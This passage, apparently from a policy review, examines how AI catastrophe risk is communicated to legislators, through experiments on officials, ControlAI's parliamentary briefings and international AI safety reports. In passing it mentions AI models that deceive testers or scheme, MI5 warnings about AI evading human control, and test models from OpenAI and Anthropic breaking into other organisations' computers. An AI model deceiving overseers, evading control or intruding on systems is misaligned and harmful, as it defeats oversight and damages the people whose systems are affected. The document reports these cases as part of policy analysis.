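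None of these studies measured whether people understood a probability. Georgiadis, Johanna, AI Impacts, and Kestin and Soares all asked participants for their own estimates, which have no correct answer. AI Impacts also asked people whether they had understood an argument, but didn't check. Hou and colleagues used a reading test only to exclude careless participants. A test of understanding could show people the one-sentence version of the Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe estimate and ask what the 10 percent refers to. Anyone who thought it meant the share of humanity that dies would have misread the sentence, but researchers who measured only alarm could count that person's response as a success.

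## Experiments on legislators and officials

Legislators and their staff have to draft bills and persuade committees, so a warning about AI may affect them differently from the public. Researchers can seldom test this because officials are few and busy, and only a handful of randomised experiments have used them as subjects.

### What state legislators clicked on

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the main experiment on presenting AI policy to lawmakers. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar on AI for state legislators that December.

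Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the message, combining three kinds of content with two frames, and randomly assigned one to each office. Some offices got a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others got neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. One frame stressed economic and technological competition, and the other stressed AI's social and ethical effects. They counted clicks on the story or fact sheet, clicks to register for the webinar, and webinar attendance.

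Offices that received expert information engaged 28 percent more than the control group, and those that received a narrative engaged 34 percent more. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic frames engaged legislators equally well, regardless of party.

Those percentages are relative gains. Converting them to absolute gains requires the share of control offices that engaged, which neither the article's abstract nor the pair's summary for a London School of Economics blog gives. If 2 percent of control offices engaged, expert information brought in about 6 more offices per 1,000 emailed and a narrative about 7. If 20 percent did, the figures are 56 and 68. In an example from a talk hosted by Quorum, whose software sends emails to legislators, legislative offices opened 21 percent of one set of emails and 23 percent of another. People rarely click a link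 in an email they haven't opened, so if the AI emails were opened at similar rates, the gains were at most roughly six or seven percentage points.

A click shows at most that someone in the office was curious. That person was often an aide, who may have closed the page after a sentence, and some email security programs open links before anyone sees the message. Part of the gain may also come from what was linked, since a fact sheet about AI is more tempting to open than a think tank's website. Attending a webinar takes more effort but doesn't show what anyone learned either. The blog post calls narratives "just as persuasive" as expert information and suggests that stories help legislators get up to speed quickly, but the experiment measured neither persuasion nor knowledge.

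Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. These comparisons are not randomized, so other differences between the states could explain either pattern. If staffing explains why some legislatures engaged more, email is least effective with the legislatures that most need outside information.

### Beliefs that follow the evidence

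Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested whether expert evidence changes officials' minds. In a national survey, Lee showed American local and state policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. The evidence suited Republicans in some debates and Democrats in others. Lee compared officials who saw the evidence with those who did not, and compared the same officials' answers before and after they saw it.

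Officials in Lee's study moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's published code and got nearly identical results. This makes a serious error in the calculations unlikely, but it doesn't show that other officials would respond the same way.

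The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to explain to legislators that developers do not program deception into AI systems, a point on which researchers broadly agree. They are much less useful for communicating the probability of extinction, because shifting an official towards Hubinger's estimate also means shifting them away from the estimates of experts who disagree with him. Officials also take the survey without a lobbyist there to dispute what they read.

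Officials who accept evidence can also draw conclusions that the researchers did not want. Briscese and List (2026), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, summarise their earlier study of policymakers who had been too optimistic about an incentive to open college savings accounts. After learning that a large experiment had found no effect, the policymakers adjusted their views of the incentive but also became less keen on running experiments. An official who learns that safety tests missed a dangerous behaviour might likewise decide that testing is a waste of money, even though the researcher who briefed her wanted better tests.

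To find out why this happens, Briscese and List planned a new experiment for 2026 with 100 to 300 people who help run state savings programmes. One group sees the disappointing results of a study on retirement savings, another sees the same results with reasons to trust the study, and a control group sees neither. The reasons should reduce the effect if officials turn against experiments because they doubt the study, but should make little difference if officials just dislike experiments with disappointing results.

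### Numbers and the decision to act

Many intelligence agencies give probabilities in words, partly because they fear that numbers will look more scientific than they are and embolden readers. To test this concern, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran the same experiments on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers attending advanced courses, and on members of the public recruited online.

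Participants read about a proposed action, such as a raid to free three aid workers held by ISIS in Syria. In one version, analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in the compound and, if they were, "very likely" that Special Forces could rescue them alive. There was an "even chance" of American casualties, and harm to civilians was "unlikely". Other participants read the same text with 65, 80, 50 and 35 percent in place of those words. Everyone then rated their support for acting and for waiting to gather more information on seven-point scales.

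The raid just described was the "neutral" version. Friedman and colleagues also wrote a more promising version and a less promising one. Two other scenarios were about a drone strike and aid to local security forces. The table shows how much support for acting changed when numbers replaced words.

| Participants | Neutral hostage scenario | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | −0.92 | −0.10 (not significant) |
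| 199 officials at Air University | −0.81 | Not tested |
| 1,458 members of the public | −0.98 | −0.45 |

Reading numbers did not make participants more willing to support risky actions. The article's abstract claims that numbers make decision-makers less willing to do so, but for officials, the evidence for this comes mostly from one version of one scenario. Across all the scenarios, officials at the War College supported action about equally whether they read words or numbers. Among officials at Air University, average support for delay also rose from 3.14 to 4.11 when they read numbers.

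The way Friedman and colleagues translated words into numbers may explain part of the caution. They cite an earlier review in which people took "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent, "likely" 69 percent and "very likely" 85 percent. Someone who read the words that way would infer a 59 percent chance of a successful rescue and a 16 percent chance of harming civilians. The numerical version gives 52 and 35 percent, which describes a worse mission. But participants who read the words also saw them in order on a scale, which may have brought their interpretations closer to the intended values. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by first asking officials what each word means to them and then using those numbers.

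It is also unclear which choice in AI policy is the risky one. A senator who becomes more cautious after reading "10 percent" might vote to restrict AI development, or might refuse to restrict a valuable industry on uncertain evidence. She might also ask for a study, which could improve her decision or merely postpone it. The experiment doesn't show which of these responses a numerical estimate would make more likely.

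Friedman and colleagues also asked the War College officials and another 1,561 members of the public to estimate probabilities themselves. Most of the 35 questions had answers the researchers could check, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Roughly half of the participants used percentages, and the rest chose from seven verbal terms. The researchers scored accuracy by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

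Officials who used percentages scored 14 percent worse on average than those who used words, and members of the public who used percentages scored 11 percent worse. Overconfidence caused the gap. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points from 50, while the estimates of officials who used words were 19 points from it. The difference in scores came mainly from the least accurate participants and was not significant among officials with better than median scores.

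When Schumer asked a room of experts for their p(doom), he may therefore have encouraged some of them to sound surer than they were. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

### Recent experiments on officials and AI

The closest anyone has come to testing officials on an AI catastrophe is a study of nuclear threats. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) surveyed 117 British MPs in October 2024 and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. The threat is either vague, explicitly nuclear, or explicitly nuclear with an automated system that would launch the weapons.

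Both explicit threats seemed more credible than the vague one and made respondents more willing to back down. Automating the threat made it somewhat more credible still, though not consistently across the samples. Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to launch weapons by accident than one under human control, while the MPs' answers showed no significant difference. With only 117 MPs, the study could have missed a modest effect, so this doesn't prove that MPs worry less about accidents. Each MP also read every version of the threat, which may have affected their comparisons.

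Other recent work studies AI as an adviser. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 similar members of the public to see whether soldiers rely too much or too little on AI recommendations. One worry is that the pressures of battle would make soldiers more inclined to trust a faulty system (Defense One, 2026). In Italy, researchers have registered an experiment, *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, in which policymakers choose among evidence summaries written by AI, by experts, or by AI under expert supervision.

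None of these experiments tests how to communicate the risk that AI itself could cause a catastrophe. No published study appears to have randomly assigned legislators, their staff or officials to different messages about that risk.

### How far other results carry over

Until somebody runs such a study, communicators have to rely on experiments on the public or on other subjects. The results of Friedman and colleagues give some justification for relying on experiments on the public. In the neutral hostage scenario, numbers reduced support by nearly the same amount in all three groups. But across all the scenarios, the effect on the War College officials was much smaller than on the public. The effect on officials was −0.10, and its margin of error of nearly 0.3 points excludes the public's −0.45. Someone who had tested only the public would have correctly predicted how officials reacted to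 the hostage raid but overestimated their reaction to the other decisions.

The MPs' answers about accidental launches suggest that judgements about AI in particular may not carry over from one group to another. But such comparisons are hard to interpret. The West Point cadets had received training in AI and answered in May 2025, while the public answered in 2022, so any difference between them could come from military life, the training, or three years of news about AI.

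Findings about how people read a number probably apply best to policymakers, since an aide can mistake "10 percent" for a share of the population as easily as anyone else. Findings about what moves people to act are riskier to apply. A message that persuades a voter to write to a legislator may not persuade the legislator's aide, who has to think about committees, costs and co-sponsors.

Results from other policy fields raise similar doubts. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes a series of trials on substance use. Legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the email told a story about the sender's own experience or reasons for studying the subject, and less often when it told someone else's story. Schiff and Schiff's narratives did well even though they also used someone else's story, that of Robert Williams. The two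 results may not conflict, because the Penn State team compared a story with the same information without a story, while Schiff and Schiff compared theirs with an email about a think tank. Schiff and Schiff also compared narratives with expert information and found no clear difference. An AI researcher who has watched a model deceive its testers could try telling that story in the first person, but nobody has tested whether it would help.

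Results about AI policy also go out of date. In 2021, legislators and their staff could click on an email about AI without taking sides in a political fight. By March 2026, Axios was reporting thousands of state bills on AI and record spending by industry-backed political groups against candidates who favour tougher rules. Legislators now have more reason to pay attention to AI, but also to be wary of whoever writes to them about it.

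### A trial with legislative staff

A trial of messages about catastrophic risk need not be large or expensive. Researchers could offer legislative offices a one-page briefing and randomly assign each office to one of three groups:

1. Offices in the estimate group read the one-sentence version of the Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe estimate, which gives 10 percent if AI advances rapidly and 2 percent if it advances slowly.
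2. Offices in the incident group read the same estimate, followed by an account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.
3. Offices in the control group read a page of the same length about data centres and electricity, and get the risk briefing after the trial.

Comparing the estimate group with the incident group would show what effect the incident adds. Comparing either with the control group would show whether the briefing changes views of AI at all. The researchers should assign each office to a single group, because aides at neighbouring desks would discuss the briefings. Some legislators also talk across state lines, as in the "Frontier AI Legislators" chat, so all members of such a group should receive the same version. A later trial could replace the written incident with a live demonstration. The nonprofit CivAI already demonstrates AI's dangers to lawmakers, according to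 Pluribus News.

The main outcome should be understanding, which researchers could measure by asking aides to explain in their own words what the 10 percent refers to, by when, and on what condition. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a "Personal Understanding Statement," in which the person responsible for a decision about an AI system sets out what they have understood. Its developers have tried this only by role-playing a fictional company's decision, but legislative aides could write a shorter version. Graders who don't know which briefing an aide read would score the answers, and the researchers would ask again two weeks later to see what the aides still understood.

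Aides would also give their own estimate of the risk and say which policies they favour. They can state these views without giving anything up, so the trial also needs at least one choice that involves a trade-off. Briscese and List ask officials to divide 100 lottery tickets between two prizes, a $1,000 donation to charity and free help from University of Chicago researchers with evaluating a programme. Ethics rules restrict gifts to congressional staff, but the choice could instead be about how aides use their time. The researchers running the trial could offer each office one half-hour meeting, with either an expert on AI testing or an expert on another subject before the legislature. Months later, public records would show which members had sponsored bills on AI or asked about it at hearings.

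The number of offices limits what such a trial can detect. If half of the aides in the estimate group explain the 10 percent correctly, the researchers would need about 170 offices in each of the two groups to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 65 percent in the incident group. A control group of the same size would bring the total to about 510 offices, nearly the number of voting members of Congress. Detecting a rise to 70 percent would take about 280 offices across all three groups.

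Email alone is unlikely to recruit that many. Only about 2 percent of the state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues emailed took part in their survey. Briscese and List planned to recruit in person at a conference of state treasurers, and AI researchers could do the same at the courses and briefings that staff already attend. Polling firms do reach some of Congress's roughly 12,000 aides, as the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) shows.

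Another design gets more information from fewer people. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, how he briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state on behalf of a legislative caucus. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator. This gave him some 1,200 pairs of legislator and bill, about 300 of them with a briefing. He could then compare each legislator's positions on the bills he had explained with their positions on the others. Researchers could do the same with bills on AI testing, whistleblowers and emergency shutdown. The method works less well if the bills are closely related, because a legislator who hears why testing matters may also start to favour a shutdown rule.

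Whichever design they choose, the researchers should register the main outcome in advance and publish each group's results in absolute terms, so that readers can tell how large a 28 percent gain is. An advocacy group could write the messages, but people with no stake in the result should assign offices to groups and score the answers. All the groups should start at the same time. Otherwise, if another AI system broke into a company halfway through, the researchers could not separate the effect of their briefing from that of the news.

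## What advocates report from briefing lawmakers

No one has run a trial with legislators, so the best evidence on briefings about AI catastrophe comes from the people who give them. They can describe what lawmakers asked, found confusing and agreed to do. But they also choose what to record, and most depend on donors to fund their work. Their accounts are case studies, which can show how a briefing goes but not how often briefings work or why.

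### Forty-five minutes in Westminster

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings on superintelligence to British legislators for ControlAI. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez first approached people known to be interested in AI but found this slow, so she began emailing widely and following up until somebody answered.

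A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and usually two advisers attend. She hands over the list of people who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of the leading AI companies. She then asks what could worry the people who build this technology, and explains how developers train AI systems and why they can't fully control the result. Her evidence includes Apollo Research's scheming paper, opinion polls and recent newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep.

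At the end she asks the lawmaker to support a three-part statement. The first part says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority to reduce. The second contrasts specialised AI, which it says has benefits, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster, according to lgonza and a co-author.

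### From one in three to one in two

In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported the campaign. In March 2026 ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), put the figure at about one in two. lgonza and the co-author give it as 48.5 percent and define it as the share of lawmakers who signed after a briefing, among those who had not already backed the campaign. It excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. García Martínez gave no such definition for the 2025 figure.

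Timing may explain some of the rise. A lawmaker who was briefed in early May 2025 and signed in June would count as a supporter only in the second figure. García Martínez adds that the first supporters took a risk by signing early. Once 40 to 50 had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, who could see names they trusted on the list. If only a third of the first 70 lawmakers ever signed, nearly two thirds of the next 70 must have done so to bring the total to 48.5 percent. Better briefings could explain this, but so could a friendlier audience, since someone who comes on a colleague's recommendation is already partly persuaded.

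The briefings also don't account for all the signatures. If each of the campaign's roughly 160 meetings was with a different lawmaker who had not yet signed, a 48.5 percent success rate would produce about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 from people who signed before a briefing or without one. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails, so colleagues may have recruited many of the rest.

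She writes that the message is "spreading faster and faster". Signatures did speed up in 2025, rising from about 25 in mid-May to more than 100 in December, or about 11 a month, when City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* covered the campaign. Over the next five months the pace fell to about five a month, and in August the website of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* campaign still gave the total as "over 125". Her claim also covers supporters' speeches and articles, which did become more frequent in the winter of 2025–26.

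### What a signature refutes

García Martínez reports that when ControlAI first showed its statement to staff and MPs, they all predicted that "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." The 125 signatures prove them wrong, but they may have been right that the word puts many lawmakers off. About half of the lawmakers in the 48.5 percent count did not sign, and ControlAI did not offer a similar group a version that said "catastrophe" instead. This was because García Martínez regards extinction as the core of the message, and she wants far more evidence before changing a core message than a minor one. That is a defensible way to stay honest, but it means the campaign can't show how much the word deterred lawmakers from signing.

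Signing also commits a lawmaker to less than it seems. The statement mentions extinction only when reporting what other people have said, and that report is true whether or not AI is dangerous. Labour members could easily support the call for binding regulation because their manifesto had promised it, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out. Only the claim that superintelligence would compromise security requires signatories to take a position on the technology.

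Signatories can therefore worry about quite different things. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, argued in the Commons for stricter vetting of AI models. According to Westminster Brief's record, her example was the more than three million sexualised images produced with the chatbot Grok.

### Advice from the meetings

García Martínez advises advocates to name their authorities before making the claim. If a campaigner says that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker asks "How so?" and the campaigner has to prove it without any standing as an expert. If the campaigner instead says that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the AI companies have warned of extinction, the lawmaker asks why they did. Some lawmakers suspect the companies of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez replies that independent scientists give the same warning, and that some employees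 were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

This is a sensible way to begin, but a list of worried experts omits the ones who aren't worried, such as Yann LeCun.

She also advises starting from what the listener already accepts. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Someone with that view will not follow an argument about AI systems that scheme, so she first explains how training works and avoids terms such as "frontier systems". She also points out that engineers must show that a bridge or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it, and asks why AI should be different. Most lawmakers understand the comparison, though it can sidetrack the conversation into a long discussion of bridges. The comparison supports testing AI before release. A ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI later asked for, also requires arguing that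 no test could make it safe.

She also gives lawmakers short lines they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", because anyone who signs will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues. Some supporters have since made the case themselves. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt cites company heads, MI5 and the AI Security Institute before making his own argument, much as she recommends.

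Repetition can also spread mistakes. The LabourList article reports that experts warn of an extinction risk "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. The 2023 statement called on governments to give AI the same kind of priority as those dangers, but did not compare the size of the risks. The headline on ControlAI's website makes the same change. The new version is easier to remember, but it attributes a risk estimate to people who did not give one.

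The last piece of advice came from a parliamentarian who interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what action to take, saying that one could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now mentions practical steps earlier in the meeting. This agrees with the research on frightening messages, which work better when they include a way to respond.

### Reports from Washington

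In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus, then at the Center for AI Safety, held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus went on personal initiative, after one prominent figure in AI governance had advised against it. Most of the staff were legislative assistants or correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director. Orpheus described the security risks of advanced AI and some ideas for regulating it, but rarely stressed loss of control, which Orpheus later regretted.

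Orpheus had expected scepticism and met little. Some staff already worried about systems like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. But most were glad that somebody else was working on the problem and had no plans to work on it themselves. About one office in ten was considering legislation. Orpheus counted about four people who both cared a lot about extinction and could help advance a bill, equivalent to 6 to 8 percent of the meetings.

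That is far below ControlAI's 48.5 percent, but Orpheus applied a stricter test. ControlAI's supporters faced a similar test in March 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs backed it, but Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported in May that the government had not backed it.

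The two advocates independently reached several of the same conclusions. Both warn that lawmakers and their staff are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so both judge a meeting by the actions that follow, such as an introduction to a colleague or a draft sent for comment. Staff often asked Orpheus for draft legislation, which is another such action. Orpheus started with ideas from a paper of more than 20 pages and switched to a one-page summary halfway through.

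Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, reported in 2025 that the group had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years with at most ten employees. It wrote a model bill requiring outside audits of the most advanced AI systems, then revised it to appeal to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Three congressional offices accepted the group's edits to their bills. None of those bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress.

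He does not name the three offices, because naming them would breach Washington's conventions, so outsiders can't check the claim. He was also appealing for money, and warned that the group would close without new funding within 30 days. That gave him a reason to present its record favourably, yet he still could not point to a law. As he acknowledges, even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with junior staff, so the number of meetings alone is weak evidence of influence.

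### Other people's priorities

The official lists of British ministers' meetings don't record what ministers thought of the technology companies' case. The public arguments of people with other priorities come closest to a counterpart to García Martínez's account.

In *We can't base artificial intelligence laws off of the risks*, Boyd-Wallis complained in 2023 that politicians were thinking about imagined dangers instead of known ones. He cited his own research, in which only 23 percent of MPs understood the implications of AI. He and García Martínez agree that MPs know too little, but he would talk to them about facial recognition, privacy and the health service. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomes emergency shutdown powers but says Britain must also stop relying on foreign technology,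 which would help his company.

García Martínez found that parliamentarians were grateful for a chance to ask basic questions about AI. They might have been equally grateful to Boyd-Wallis, and half of them might have signed a statement about facial recognition. If so, García Martínez's success rate reflects legislators' desire for someone to explain AI to them much more than the strength of the case for extinction risk.

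### The comparison with eight campaigns

lgonza and the co-author tried to find out whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Their ties to ControlAI are a conflict of interest, which they declare, and their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI itself. They chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns for comparison, which makes the test harder for ControlAI.

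ControlAI reportedly recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of the other campaigns compared, but that depends on who is counted. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, counted only MPs, while ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories were MPs. The table gives recalculated rates for the campaigns with comparable figures.

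| Campaign | All parliamentarians per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 45 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 118 | 118 |

Among MPs alone, ControlAI gained supporters no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. MPs only had to sign a parliamentary motion to support The Big Ask, which commits them to little, though the campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

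The two writers also conclude that ControlAI got more signatures than Zero Hour for each person working on Parliament, but their figures don't show which campaign did better. ControlAI got about 31 a year per person. The writers estimate that Zero Hour had one or two such people, which works out at 22 to 45 signatures each.

They argue that ControlAI began with none of the advantages the others had, such as famous supporters, founders with contacts in Parliament or existing public support. This overlooks the list of names that opens its briefings, which gives ControlAI something few campaigners have: a warning from the heads of the industry it wants to restrict. ControlAI also had a YouGov poll to show lawmakers, in which 87 percent of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

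Their better argument is that lawmakers have spoken so openly about extinction only in the UK, where ControlAI has done most of its work. They admit they can't tell how many of these lawmakers would have reached the same view without a briefing. Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up the first government institute to test AI models, so its politicians had other reasons to think about the subject.

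### Who accepts a briefing

The 125 signatories are 8.9 percent of all British parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. The roughly 160 meetings therefore reached at most about one parliamentarian in nine, unless many were group meetings. The success rate covers only those who accepted a meeting, who were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails.

ControlAI could have dealt with this problem with little extra work, because it planned to contact every lawmaker anyway. If it had invited them in random order, it could have compared everyone in the first half, including those who declined, with those still waiting for an invitation. Researchers could then have searched Hansard, the official record of debates, to count how many in each group went on to raise the subject.

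A researcher would have to talk to signatories to find out what they understood, and could ask them a month later what the 2023 statement says, who signed it and whether it gives a probability. The error in LabourList suggests that some would answer incorrectly, and ControlAI's web editor might too.

### Whether events did the work

In the summer of 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. By the autumn, British politicians were talking about AI differently. In July, the government press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* had announced a taskforce to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that on September 9, the day of Hubinger's warning, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security but could also make the country safer. The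 Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that on November 30 he told a committee the world was at a "tipping point".

This could have happened without any briefings from campaigners. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's view to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies, and also refers to a recent cyberattack on the welfare department. It does not credit campaigners, though a prime minister has good reason to cite officials instead of a pressure group. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko based his proposals to give the institute legal powers partly on the Hugging Face break-in. Miotti, who heads ControlAI and would presumably have preferred to credit the briefings, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Coxon's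 resignation had "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up".

The strongest version of this explanation can't be right, because all 125 signatures, the shutdown amendment and two House of Lords debates came before July. Earlier events may have helped, since García Martínez herself credits sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Lord Fairfax, who opened one of the January debates, based his question on an MI5 warning about AI systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

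Events also don't determine how politicians respond. In September, with the same break-ins in the news, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that AI safety is moving from technology policy to national security, which makes governments readier to restrict companies whatever the economic cost. ControlAI had been calling superintelligence a security threat long before the article appeared. But anyone would call an AI system that breaks into companies a security problem, so the shared wording is weak evidence of ControlAI's influence.

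The campaign's main contribution was probably having people and proposals ready. ControlAI drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that Sobel introduced on September 8 (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists John McDonnell and Zac Goldsmith among them, and both had supported the campaign before the summer. After the break-ins, Lord Clement-Jones, another supporter, proposed emergency shutdown powers in the Lords.

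The government turned down both the ban and the shutdown powers. Burnham wants an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, which is well short of prohibiting superintelligence. The campaign got its proposals onto the agenda, but the Prime Minister chose a different proposal after hearing from his own institute and the companies.

ControlAI could help separate the two explanations by publishing the dates of its briefings. Researchers could then check whether, after July, lawmakers who had already been briefed spoke about losing control of AI more often than similar colleagues who had not. The September letter would be a poor test, because ControlAI published it and probably sent it to its own contacts first. Speeches in Hansard would be a fairer test, provided researchers also compared how often the same people had mentioned AI before their briefings.

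## Official assessments and briefing documents

Much of what government scientists and company leaders know reaches ministers in written documents. Since 2023, governments have set up two international assessments of AI. Developers write technical arguments that a particular system is safe, advocacy groups write briefing books, and security agencies issue warnings. These documents differ in who decides the final wording and how much of the evidence a reader can check.

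### Two international reports and the climate panel

The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a scientific report on general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report contains no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about the report.

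Bengio and colleagues describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly while evidence about its dangers accumulates slowly. A government that acts early on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for strong evidence may act after the harm is done. The term makes clear that waiting is also risky, but it doesn't help a minister decide which risk is greater. Bengio and colleagues could hardly help with that decision without recommending a policy.

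The report describes expert disagreement in words. On whether humans could lose control of AI, the first full edition, in January 2025, said some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but took it seriously because the harm would be so severe. It gave no probability of its own. This avoids false precision, and 100 experts would struggle to agree on a number. But a minister can't tell whether "some" means three people or forty, or what any of them would count as modest. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave separate figures for its two camps, which show much more clearly how far apart experts can be.

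The UN General Assembly created its own AI panel in August 2025, and the panel's 40 members serve until February 2029, according to Minkara's profile published by the UN's Washington office. Desmarais (2026) reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel has so far published one assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on July 1. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

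In its press release, the United Nations (2026) called the preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Bengio's other report had already appeared twice, though it focuses on safety and involved fewer countries. The UN also warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Legislators should not treat similar warnings in the two reports as independent confirmation, because Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the panel behind the other with the journalist Maria Ressa.

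The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments far more control. Scientists draft its summaries for policymakers, and government delegates then approve each summary line by line, with the scientists present. A government that has accepted every sentence finds it awkward to dismiss the summary later. The procedure also helps with fairness, one of the three qualities that Cash and colleagues think advice needs. However, it takes time, and the wording has to be acceptable to every delegation.

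Those drawbacks would be greater for AI. Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, months before the summer's break-ins. A negotiation lasting many months could produce a text that was out of date before anyone approved it. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could also have held up sentences it disliked. It can't block the UN panel's findings under the present arrangement, but because it voted against the panel, it can easily ignore them. As a compromise, scientists could publish freely and governments could negotiate only a short statement of which findings they accept.

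### Safety cases and briefing books

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a narrower document than a report written for every government. This document, called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* that the main conclusion is often a plain yes or no, such as "releasing this system does not pose an unacceptable risk", although the evidence seldom justifies certainty. When they worked through an argument that a model cannot give dangerous help to cyberattackers, they found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, but the attempt could improve the argument. They also proposed ways to communicate confidence to executives, who have to decide without studying every step.

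A simplified example shows why executives need that information. Suppose the argument depends on four premises:

1. The tests cover the kinds of attack that matter.
2. The testers drew out everything the model can do.
3. The model failed the tests.
4. Nobody can make the model much more capable after its release.

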